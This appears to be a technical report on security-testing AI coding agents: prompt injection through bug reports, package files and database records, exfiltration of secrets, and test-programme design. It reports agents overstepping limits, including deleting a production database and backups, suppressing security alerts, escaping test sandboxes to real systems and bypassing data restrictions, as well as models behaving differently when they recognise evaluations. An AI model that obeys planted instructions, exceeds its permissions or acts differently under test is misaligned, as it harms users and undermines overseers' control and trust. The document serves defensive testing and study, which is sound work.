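| Training data | Code published where model developers will collect it | No |
| An invented package name | A free account with the package registry | No, but their package runs on the victim's computer |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant text for an agent to find without having access to the user's conversation with it. The survey describes a case where text in project files, including package documentation, made GitHub Copilot run commands. Running commands is a different harm from writing vulnerable code, but the planted text reaches the agent the same way in both cases.

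Someone who controls a package can often attack its users with ordinary malicious code, so planting an instruction for the coding agent may add little. The instruction could still help the attacker, because a scanner that looks for harmful code may ignore an instruction in a comment, and a flaw that the agent writes into the project remains after the project stops using the package.

An outsider could also skip the bug report and submit a flawed pull request. Maintainers are likely to check a stranger's code with some care, but they may trust a patch from their own agent more. Chen and colleagues assume a project that merges the agent's patches automatically once the tests pass, or one with a careless reviewer. If maintainers review the agent's patches as strictly as a stranger's, the misleading report loses much of its advantage.

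## What must be tested when an agent also runs code?

An agent that runs code can do harm before anyone reviews the result. Suppose an agent adds the document importer to a project and runs the project's existing tests to check its work. When the tests run, a command that an attacker planted in one of the test files sends the developer's passwords to the attacker's server. If the new importer is flawless, it would still pass every exploit test, and the run would raise the agent's secure pass rate even though the passwords were stolen.

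An attack that manipulates an agent into running commands may leave no trace in the code it writes, so the test oracle has to check the session as well as the code. This requires a record of the commands that ran, what changed on the machine and what data left it, and a rule for what the task permitted.

### From a question to a database query

The simplest system of this kind is a chatbot that answers questions from a database. The generated code is a single query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and nobody reads the query before it runs. Suppose the company with the document importer lets customers ask about their uploads. Customer 17 asks for a list of their documents, and the model writes:

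```
SELECT name FROM documents WHERE owner = 17
```

The program around the model runs this query on the database and gives the result back to the model, which turns it into an answer. If customer 17 asks for everybody's documents instead, the model might write:

```
SELECT name FROM documents
```

The attacker makes a request in plain language, the model writes the whole SQL query, and the program runs it using an account that can read every customer's records. In an ordinary SQL injection, the attacker instead inserts a command into a query written by a programmer. The code itself has no flaw, as with the spreadsheet service in the opening section.

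Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, named this prompt-to-SQL injection and tested it on a job-listing site with a chatbot whose database account could read and change everything. They tried each attack 30 times because the model's output varied slightly even with the randomness setting at zero. With the standard instructions, the chatbot always complied with requests to delete a table, change another user's phone number or list all users. They then added instructions that forbade changes to the database and access to other users' data, but found wordings that got past both restrictions every time. They also got past both with each of the other six models they tried, including GPT-4. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well refuse more often.

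An attacker can manipulate the chatbot without talking to it. In one test, Pedro and colleagues hid an instruction in a job posting. When another user asked for the descriptions of all postings, the chatbot changed somebody's email address in the database and then answered the question normally. An oracle that checked only the answer would have passed the chatbot. To catch the attack, a tester has to compare the database before and after the question.

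### What the database can refuse

Pedro and colleagues repeated their attacks on an online bookshop with four defences:

| Defence | How it works | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | The chatbot's account can read data but not change it | Deleting or changing data, including through text hidden in a record |
| Query rewriting | A program restricts each query to the current user's data before it runs | Reading other users' data |
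| Loading data in advance | The model receives the user's own data with the question, so it doesn't need to query for it | Reading other users' data |
| A second model as a guard | It checks query results for hidden instructions before the first model reads them | False answers and changes to data caused by text hidden in a record |

None of the four stopped every attack. The guard is also a language model, so an attacker might fool it too. Permissions and rewriting don't depend on what a model makes of the request. For example, rewriting would turn the second query above into this one, which returns only customer 17's documents:

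```
SELECT name FROM (SELECT * FROM documents WHERE owner = 17) AS permitted
```

PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, can restrict an account to particular rows, although they describe permissions as applying to whole tables. Row-level restrictions can replace the rewriting program, provided the application reliably passes the customer's identity to the database.

A tester can check the permissions without using the model, by logging in to the database with the chatbot's account and sending the forbidden queries directly. If the database blocks that account from deleting a table, no prompt can make the chatbot delete it through that account. The usual testing methods work on this part of the system because its interface is known. A query rewriter must be tested with a wider range of queries, since it might handle simple ones correctly but miss an unusual one.

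The model still needs its own tests, because permissions often allow more than a particular question requires. The tester can put a different secret word in each of two customers' records, ask questions as one customer, and fail the system if the other's secret appears in any query result. The system should fail even if its final answer leaves the secret out, because the next answer might include it.

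*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same pattern beyond databases, in web pages, system commands and requests to internal servers. The flaw is usually in the application, which treats text as safe because its own model wrote it. In tests of an application that let a model request web addresses, attacks succeeded far more often with some of the seven models than with others. A low success rate with one model therefore doesn't show that the application is secure, and the company may switch models later.

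### Code interpreters

A code interpreter is a tool that runs whole programs written by a model, as in the spreadsheet service. It is harder to restrict than a database account, because a program can read files, start other programs and open network connections.

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested interpreters directly. In the second edition of Meta's CyberSecEval, a user asked a model to misuse its attached interpreter, and another model judged whether the reply complied. RedCode gave agents risky code, or a description of it, to run in a container and used scripts to check the outcome. Checking the outcome is more useful to a company, since a model can agree to a harmful request and then write a program that doesn't work. But both benchmarks mostly gave the model the dangerous request directly, whereas a coding agent may encounter danger somewhere in the project even when the user's request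 is harmless.

### Ordinary requests in a poisoned project

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested agents on 20 real open-source projects. In each project they planted a command that would send a secret from the machine to an attacker. The user, unaware of the command, asked the agent to do one of four ordinary jobs. The agents ran in containers and could act without asking for approval.

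The researchers counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a test server that stood in for the attacker's. An agent is very unlikely to send it there by accident, so there is no natural rate to subtract, unlike with vulnerable code. They also measured the alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the planted command as suspicious. GPT-4o judged this from the session logs. On a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and the human reviewers each counted 20 alerts, though they disagreed about six runs.

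The main experiment used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, with about 480 runs for each job:

| Request | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |

The agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of the bug-fix runs, so the attack's success rate was presumably low there because the agent usually didn't run the planted command, not because it was careful. A tester who measured only attack success could wrongly conclude that the agent had resisted the attack.

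Running the tests was much riskier than building the project, even among runs in which the agent had read the planted file. In those runs, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time during testing and 26.4% during building. Zhu and colleagues think that an agent inspects a configuration file when it sets up a project but treats test files as something to execute. That is plausible, but the job and the type of file both changed, because the planted command was in a configuration file for building and in a test file for the other three jobs. Comparing running tests with fixing bugs is cleaner, because the command was in a test file for both.

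The study also varied how users phrase their requests. The researchers collected real prompts from social media, grouped them into 15 styles, and chose the three that differed most from a neutral wording in a pilot. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the neutral wording, 21.1% with chatty, vague requests, 20.5% with very short ones and 26.5% with requests full of typos. Only the drop for short requests was statistically significant, and only narrowly. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers made three such comparisons.

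Zhu and colleagues suggest in one place that the drop occurs because an agent with a vague request explores more and discovers the planted file, and in another that the agent does less and never reaches it. The second explanation fits the data better. Short requests didn't raise the alert rate, and in the example they describe, the agent used its tools 37 times instead of 52 and stopped before the dangerous tests. Shorter requests would be a poor defence, since they apparently work by leaving part of the job undone.

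Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but this drop could be due to chance. The alert often came too late to stop the command. A test should therefore record when the agent raises the alert, because an alert raised after a secret has left the machine helps only with the clean-up.

Zhu and colleagues also compared agents, without any added rules:

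| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% |

Attacks succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source agent, when both used GPT-5.4. The software around the model evidently matters, so a company can't apply one agent's attack success rate to another agent that uses the same model.

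It is less clear that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer. An agent that gives up early also runs fewer planted commands, and the study's figures for completed work are inconsistent. For the same Codex runs with GPT-5.4, one table gives a task completion rate of 64.3% and another gives 36.8%. The second table gives 20.6% for OpenCode and no completed tasks for Claude Code in 610 runs, which looks more like a measurement problem than a real result. A fair ranking would need the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed.

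### Finding a way into the agent's own software

The researchers knew where the attack was in the poisoned projects because they had put it there. An auditor of a real agent first has to find a route from something an attacker controls to something harmful. The route may go through the model or through an ordinary flaw in the software around it, such as path traversal in a file-reading tool.

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of audit. AgentXploit-Bench contains 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 12 open-source AI agents and frameworks for building them. Each vulnerability comes with a runnable vulnerable version and a verifier, a fixed program that checks for the harmful outcome. The verifier runs outside the auditing agent, so the agent can't declare its own attack a success.

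The benchmark can be run in three ways:

- to score finding alone, the auditor reads the code and reports possible attack routes, without running anything;
- to score exploiting alone, the auditor receives a description of the vulnerability and has to make an attack work;
- to score the whole audit, the auditor receives the code and the running system, but no description of the vulnerability.

Separate scores for finding a route and exploiting it show which step failed in an audit. An auditor that can't find the route needs better tools for reading code, while one that finds it but can't exploit it needs a better way to learn from failed attacks. Exploit tests of finished applications have the same two steps, but when an agent runs code, the route may depend on getting a model to use a tool.

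Liang and colleagues' own system, also called AgentXploit, gives the two steps to different agents. The first follows untrusted input through the code and records possible attack routes with the evidence for each. The second attacks the running system and revises its attempts after each failure. Over three runs, AgentXploit found and exploited an average of 59.3% of the vulnerabilities, against 38.4% for Codex with the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex. Part of this lead came from extra computing, since Codex's score rose to 46.3% when it had a similar token budget.

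The overall scores also depend heavily on one project, GPT Academic, which supplies 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities. Without it, AgentXploit solved 24 of 50 in its first run and Codex solved 14. All the vulnerabilities were already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Even so, the better system missed about two fifths of the 72.

### How many attempts does a score cover?

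Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards, some of which now include success rates for prompt injection. These rates mean little without the number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a general benchmark that isn't limited to coding. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 would make the two models look similar.

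If the attempts against Sol were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that the attacks work repeatedly in some situations and hardly ever in others.

The agent's setting matters as much as the number of attack attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. An agent that mostly edits code but can also open a browser may be much easier to attack than its coding score suggests.

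A summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives adaptive attacks on coding a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case an attacker would average about 0.8 successes per scenario over 200 attempts. It could also be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, which would be a far better result.

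Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test. The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). These tests don't measure how a model responds to harmful requests from its own user. In a separate test of such requests, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

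Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews their cards in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Developers also ran most of the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 tests without the safeguards added in their products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for example, lists an isolated workspace and adjustable network access alongside the model's training. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes checks that inspect commands before they run. These safeguards can stop an attack that has fooled the model, so a test should record both whether the agent attempted the harmful action and whether anything blocked it.

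An agent's standing instructions can change the results of a security test. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study by Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh in which stronger security instructions cut the success rate of single-message attacks on a coding agent from 19.48% to 2.60%. For attacks spread over several messages, the rate fell only from 75% to 46.88%. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 77 and 32 attacks, so the exact figures may not hold up, but testing only single-message attacks would have made the instructions look more effective than they were.

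### When nobody is attacking

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. IT-Online reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, although its instructions prohibited destructive actions. OpenAI disclosed that an agent told not to send Slack messages also applied the instruction to automatic security alerts and had another agent suppress them.

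A company should therefore run some tests on a clean project with an ordinary request, using the same oracle. For example, it could ask the agent to free up disk space on a machine that also holds the only backup of a database, then check whether the backup is still there. These runs also show how often the oracle raises a false alarm. If it reports harm whenever an agent deletes a temporary file, its results in the attack tests will be hard to interpret.

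### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test that gives an agent the chance to do harm can cause real harm if the agent gets out of the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

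Those evaluations measured hacking ability, so the models were supposed to attack something. Most tests of coding agents don't ask for attacks, but an agent doing ordinary work can also reach outside systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal impact.

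The test environment should contain no real passwords or customer data and have no connection to the company's working systems. Fake secrets are sufficient and make the oracle simpler, because any copy that turns up elsewhere must have come from the test. Local copies can replace websites and package registries. The logs and the verifier should be outside the agent's reach so that it can't switch off monitoring or tamper with the evidence. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment, because a file left behind by one agent could affect the next.

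Isolation must not prevent the attack from working. If the agent can't install the packages it needs, it may never reach the planted command, and the run will look as if the agent resisted the attack. As with the download services, the tester should first check that the test can work, here by running the planted command alone in the same environment. If an agent later tries to reach a blocked address, the tester should record the attempt as a result rather than discard it as a network error.

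Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are in place. According to IT-Online, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in cybersecurity evaluations when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, which the original evaluations had left out. Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much depends on them, but it needs stronger isolation than the finished product would.

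An artificial environment may also change how the agent behaves. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi quotes it, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If an agent is more careful when it detects a test, attacks will succeed less often in the test than in real use. Realistic projects and plausible fake data make a test harder to recognise, though the tester can't easily confirm that the agent was fooled.

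## What would a complete test programme for a coding agent cover?

A company that wants to know whether an agent writes secure code and works safely has to run several tests on the same agent and project.

Suppose the company with the document importer is choosing between two agents to maintain its whole web service. The chosen agent would fix bugs, add small features, update packages and run the project's tests to check its own work. The thresholds below are invented, and another company could reasonably choose others.

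### The threat model

A threat model lists who might attack, what they control and what harm they could do. OWASP's cheat sheet on coding with AI starts from a map of trust boundaries, the points where the agent takes in material from outside or gains access to something valuable. For this company, the list might look like this:

| Who | What they control | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or visitor | Requests to the finished service | They exploit an ordinary mistake in the agent's code |
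| Anyone who can file a bug report | Text the agent reads | The agent adds a planted flaw or runs a planted command |
| The maintainer of a package the service uses | The package's documentation and files | The same |
| Nobody | Nothing | The agent copies an old flaw or deletes data by accident |

Many agents also use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to them. OWASP warns that whoever runs an MCP server can change what a tool does after a company has approved it. If the agent uses such tools, their operators belong in the table too.

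The company also writes down which attacks it won't test, because somebody might otherwise assume that a good result covers them. It leaves out attacks by employees who can edit the code directly. It also leaves out backdoors from poisoned training data, because its test runs are unlikely to contain an unknown trigger.

### Tasks from the company's own code

A tester first reads 200 randomly chosen changes from the past year and marks those that could have introduced a serious flaw. Suppose there are 30, or 15%. The tester then keeps reading until they have found 60 such changes to turn into tasks, 12 for each of five areas: permissions, file handling, database queries, requests to other servers, and protection against overload.

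For each task, the agent gets the project as it was before the change, without the later version history, and a request in the words of the original ticket. The tester prepares functional tests and an exploit, and checks them against versions of the code whose correct results are already known, as Yu and colleagues did. The company has an advantage over the makers of public benchmarks because it can decide who may open which document and write that rule down, which avoids arguments about unstated requirements.

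Tasks chosen for convenience can give misleading results. Yu and colleagues excluded fixes that changed more than ten files, and only 488 of their 1,236 records passed this and their other initial checks. A company that set the same limit would drop changes that affect the whole service, such as a new permission system. Tasks can also be concentrated in a few sources, as in CASE-Bench, where six projects supplied 67 of the 145 tasks. The company should avoid taking most of its tasks from one unusual part of the service.

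The team needs extra tasks for improving its rules file. If it used the 60 test tasks, it might end up with rules that help only on those tasks.

### Fixing the agent's version and settings

The company is testing a combination of a model, the software around it, a rules file, tools, permissions and network access. It records the exact version or setting of each and changes nothing during the tests. Testers can't always control every setting. Santos de Moura and colleagues wanted the same randomness setting for every model, but OpenAI's service accepted only the default for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

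The company should keep every generated program and session log so that testers can try new attacks on old programs even if the vendor has withdrawn the model. Researchers had to rely on stored results for two older Gemini models that Google no longer offered.

Both agents should work through the tasks in the same weeks, with the conditions mixed together. If the vendor changes a model without announcing it, the change will then affect all conditions about equally.

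The company also has to set its pass criteria before it sees any results. Yu and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than three percentage points would not matter in practice. They also named their 18 main comparisons beforehand and corrected for testing that many, because at least one would be fairly likely to look significant by chance.

### Running the layers

Each agent attempts each of the 60 tasks five times in the unmodified project, for a total of 300 runs per agent. The tester runs the functional tests, a scanner and the prepared exploits on every result.

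The tester then sends the same programs through the company's release gate, the checks that every real change has to pass, including the project's own tests, scanners, an AI reviewer and human approval. The people who approve changes don't see the prepared exploits, because real changes don't come with them. The company can then count the working but exploitable programs that would have reached customers.

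Both candidates would probably fail a limit on flaws in their unreviewed code, since even the best agent in LSCBench wrote working and secure code for only a quarter of its tasks. The company therefore sets its limit for the agent and the gate together.

A complete programme would test whether **insecure neighbouring code** makes the agent's own code less secure. Suppose 20 of the tasks have similar code elsewhere in the project. For each task, the tester makes two copies of the project, one where the similar code has the relevant security check and one where it doesn't. The tester runs the agent five times in each copy, for 200 runs in total. If the agent's code is much less secure in the copies without the check, the company should repair old code before it lets the agent work nearby.

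**Planted instructions.** The tester repeats all 60 tasks five times, with an instruction hidden in the bug report or in a package's documentation. The earlier 300 runs are the baseline, provided they used the same text without the instruction. Each task needs an additional exploit for the flaw the agent is instructed to introduce.

A tester who knows the defences then makes up to 15 attempts at each of ten goals, such as getting the agent to remove a permission check. Ten goals are too few to give a useful success rate, so the company treats every success as a defect to fix.

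**Monitored execution.** The tester monitors every run, so the first 300 also show what the agent does when nobody attacks it. In another 300 runs, the tester plants commands to send a fake secret to a test server. The agent has the same permissions and isolation as in daily use. The tester records what the agent attempted and what the isolation blocked.

| Layer | What varies | What stays fixed | Oracle | Pass criterion | Rerun after |
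|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Task and run | Agent, settings, project | Tests of intended behaviour | At least 80% of runs pass | A new model, agent software, rules file or set of tools |
| Static analysis | Task and run | The same, plus the scanner's rules | Alarms for the weakness in question | None of its own, as it is part of the gate | The same changes; after a scanner update, rescan the stored programs |
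| Exploit tests | Task and run | Agent, settings, project, gate | A harmful effect defined in advance | At most 8 of 300 runs produce a working, exploitable program that passes the gate | The same changes; after a change to the gate, send the stored programs through it again |
| Neighbouring code | Whether similar code has the security check | Task, agent, tests | Functional and exploit tests | The secure pass rate drops by less than 20 points | A new model or rules file, or a major rewrite of the project |
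| Planted instructions | Text in a bug report or package | Task, code, agent, gate | An exploit for the planted flaw | At most 8 of 300 runs produce a working program with the planted flaw that passes the gate | A new model, agent software, rules file or tool, or a new kind of attack |
| Monitored execution | The planted command and its location | Task, agent, permissions, isolation | The fake secret reaches the test server, or the agent makes a forbidden change | Neither happens in 300 runs | Any change to the agent, its tools, permissions or network access |

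The functional criterion applies in every layer, so an agent can't pass by doing very little.

### How many runs are enough?

The company wants to show that secrets leak in less than 1% of attacked runs, and that exploitable code gets past the gate in less than 5% of runs. The limit for leaks is stricter because a leak does its damage immediately, while the company can still find and repair flawed code.

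As before, n runs without a failure rule out a rate above roughly 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. If the company is prepared to accept one or two failures, it needs more runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 2% | 149 runs | 236 runs | 313 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

This is why the monitored layer has 300 runs and allows no leaks. If one secret leaks, the company has to fix the problem and start again. It can't continue to 473 runs and declare a pass, because that would give an unsafe agent a second chance to pass.

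For code that gets past the gate, the criterion allows at most eight failures in 300 runs. If the true failure rate were 5%, eight or fewer failures would occur only about 3% of the time. The criterion is demanding, since an agent and gate with a true rate of 3% would fail it slightly more often than they passed. But a 5% rate isn't negligible. If the company makes 400 changes a month and 15% of them invite a serious flaw, a 5% rate on those 60 changes means three exploitable releases a month.

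These calculations treat the 300 runs as independent, but five runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation is

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per task and r says how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 5 and r = 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 167, and a clean result rules out a leak rate above 1.8% instead of 1%. If all five runs of each task always gave the same result, the 300 runs would be worth only 60, and the limit would be almost 5%.

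Extra tasks take time to build, but in the monitored layer the tester can easily change the wording and location of the planted command for each run, which should make the results less alike.

Comparing the two agents takes more runs than one might expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual significance level, each agent needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

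runs. If 25% of one agent's programs are vulnerable and 35% of the other's, that comes to 326 runs each. For 25% against 30%, it is about 1,250. The company's 300 runs can separate agents that are ten points apart but probably not five, and overlap between runs of the same task weakens the comparison further. Even CASE-Bench, with 2,610 programs per condition, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 5.6 points.

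With 100 runs per version, the neighbouring-code layer can detect a drop of about 20 points. It would probably have detected the 35-point effect that Sun and colleagues found in C and C++ projects, but not the 8-point effect in their web tasks. If the company sees no clear drop, it can't conclude that insecure neighbouring code does no harm.

### What it costs

The programme needs 1,250 runs per agent, or 2,500 for both. In tests by Yu and colleagues, agent runs cost between $0.91 and $1.41 on average, with a limit of $2. At those prices, 2,500 runs would cost between $2,300 and $3,500. Yu and colleagues spent $38,000 on about 100,000 runs in total, a lower average of 38 cents, because most of those runs were single requests to a model.

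A company would probably pay more per run, because the agents in CASE-Bench only had to fill one small gap in the code, in at most 50 steps. At five times the price per run, the total would be $11,000 to $18,000. Short functions cost far less to generate. Santos de Moura and colleagues budgeted $600 for eight commercial models, which wrote 95,200 programs at less than a cent each.

Labour may well cost more than computing. The $38,000 appears to cover only the runs, not the ten security experts who built CASE-Bench. Rebuilding one old project took several hours of work. Of the 145 tasks, 38 needed a second round of review, and nine of those needed a third. If each of the company's 60 tasks took eight hours, one person would need 12 weeks. However, the company can reuse the tasks. Testing a later version of the agent would cost $1,100 to $1,800 in computing at CASE-Bench prices, and someone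 would still have to examine the results.

A smaller company could start with 20 tasks, running each three times in the project as it is and three times with planted commands. These 120 runs would cost less than $200 at CASE-Bench prices. If no secret leaked in the 60 attacked runs, the company could rule out a leak rate of 5% or more, assuming the runs are independent.

### What to test for each version and for each change

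The layers in the table test one version of the agent, so the company repeats them when the version changes. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models, because an upgrade can make code less secure. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses they examined. The company should therefore compare versions separately in each of its five areas. With 60 runs per area, it would notice only changes of about 25 points or more, but an overall average could hide even those.

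The gate tests each change, including changes that no person has requested or read in full. AWS and OWASP between them recommend most of the following checks:

- Scanners look for passwords and keys first, because AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* describes this as the cheapest scan for a serious problem. Scans of the source code, packages and server configuration follow.
- An automatic rule flags deleted or weakened tests. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make a failing test pass by deleting it, or by checking only that a result exists and no longer that it is correct.
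- Another rule flags files the request didn't mention, especially rules files and scripts that run automatically. Reviewers tend to concentrate on the requested change and miss the rest.
- An AI reviewer uses a different model from the one that wrote the code.
- A named person approves the change and remains responsible for it.

If somebody finds a vulnerability after release, the company repairs it and turns it into a new test task. It also runs the new exploit on the stored programs to see how often the agent made the same mistake before.

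### Who decides when the tests disagree?

AWS leaves the decision to merge a change with a person and requires documented approval for any exception to a blocked finding. The company still needs rules for particular conflicts:

- **The exploit works but the scanner reports nothing.** The change is vulnerable and stays blocked, whatever the reviewers think of the code.
- **The scanner raises an alarm but the exploit fails.** A security engineer reads the code and tries variants of the attack. They can approve an exception, with a written reason.
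- **Only the AI reviewer reports a problem.** The owner of the change tries to confirm it with a test, and asks the security engineer if that isn't possible.
- **A functional test and a security test contradict each other.** One might expect colleagues to see each other's documents while the other forbids it. The manager responsible for the service decides on the policy, and a developer corrects the wrong test.
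- **The agent did well in its version tests, but this change fails.** The change stays blocked, because a low average says nothing in favour of a program that has just failed.

The person who wants the change released shouldn't approve its exception. That person often has a deadline to meet.

### What existing guidance covers

In the guidance from OWASP, AWS and government agencies, controls and checks on individual changes get more attention than repeated tests of a coding agent:

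| Guidance | Checks on code | Measures for the agent | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP cheat sheet | Package checks, adversarial tests, human review and a responsible owner | Isolation, few permissions, approved tools | No method for measuring how often an agent fails |
| AWS framework | Scans that block critical findings, AI review, human approval of most changes | Written security rules, specifications, restricted tools | No repeated runs or failure rates |
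| NIST SP 800-218A | Evaluation of all code before use | Practices for developing AI models and building them into software | Excludes deployment and operation |
| Joint guidance from national agencies (2026) | Checks on an agent's output and on third-party components | Regular evaluations and red-teaming, limited access, human approval of costly actions | Covers agents in general and treats evaluation methods as immature |

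OWASP comes closest to the programme in its advice on evidence. It tells teams to judge security by adversarial tests and independent analysis rather than by whether all tests pass. It also tells them not to let an agent write both security-critical code and the only tests for it. AWS suggests that teams use the problems that scanners and reviewers find to improve the agent's written rules. This gives a company some feedback about its agent, but it can't show how often the agent makes mistakes that the scanners and reviewers miss. AWS describes the framework as independent of any product, but it sells the tools in its examples.

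*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-218A, is mainly about developing AI models. It is voluntary for private companies and describes itself as a starting point, not a checklist. It does not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because it assumes that all code will be evaluated for vulnerabilities before use.

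The most relevant official advice from 2026 is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency co-published it with agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to CIO Dive, the agencies recommend regular evaluations of agents, including red-teaming, and human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. They also advise organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the document ends with a call for evaluations designed specifically for agents. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommends regular red-teaming and adversarial testing.

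*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Maintaining a service that stores customers' documents hardly fits that description. The company could reduce the risk by giving the agent a copy of the code without customer data and no access to the live service. It would still have to judge whether the work is then low-risk, because a pass rate can't determine that.

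Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in a speech reported by The Record that AI coding tools should be designed and trained from the start not to introduce vulnerabilities. Buyers can find out whether a tool meets that standard only by testing the code it generates. A blog post the centre published with the speech called the current risks of AI-generated code "intolerable" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*.

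### Are strict gates on each change enough?

Someone could argue that the company should skip most of this programme and spend the money on its gate. Customers run the released code, not the agent's average output, and a gate examines that code directly. It also works the same way after the vendor updates the model, whereas a measured failure rate may be out of date within weeks. Booth and colleagues' assumption about evaluating all code before use also supports this argument, because if every change is properly evaluated, it shouldn't matter who or what wrote it.

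This is a good argument for building the gate first. A company that has no checks on its changes would gain more from adding checks than from learning how often its agent makes mistakes. For an agent that makes a few simple changes a month in an isolated environment without secrets, the gate alone may be enough.

But a gate can't undo harm done while the agent is working, such as the theft of a password. Isolation can prevent such harm, but the company has to test the agent inside the isolated environment to find out whether it does.

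A gate also depends on human reviewers, and a coding agent can produce changes faster than they can read them. AWS says one agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon, and warns that reviewers who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have more time for each suspicious change.

Reviewers may also react to the wrong signals. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and identified 1,293 related to security. Reviewers took longer over these and accepted a smaller share of them than of other pull requests by agents. But rejection was linked more strongly to complexity and wordiness than to explicit security topics, so a short, tidy change with a missing permission check might pass review easily. This evidence is indirect, because many of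 the pull requests were meant to improve security and the study analysed which ones were accepted, not whether reviewers noticed vulnerabilities.

Finally, the company can learn how strict its gate is only by testing it on code with known flaws, which the programme's runs supply. If the agent writes 100 working but exploitable programs and the gate stops 70 of them, its true detection rate for flaws like these is probably between 60% and 78%. The company can then decide whether to improve the gate, change the agent or keep the agent away from certain parts of the service.
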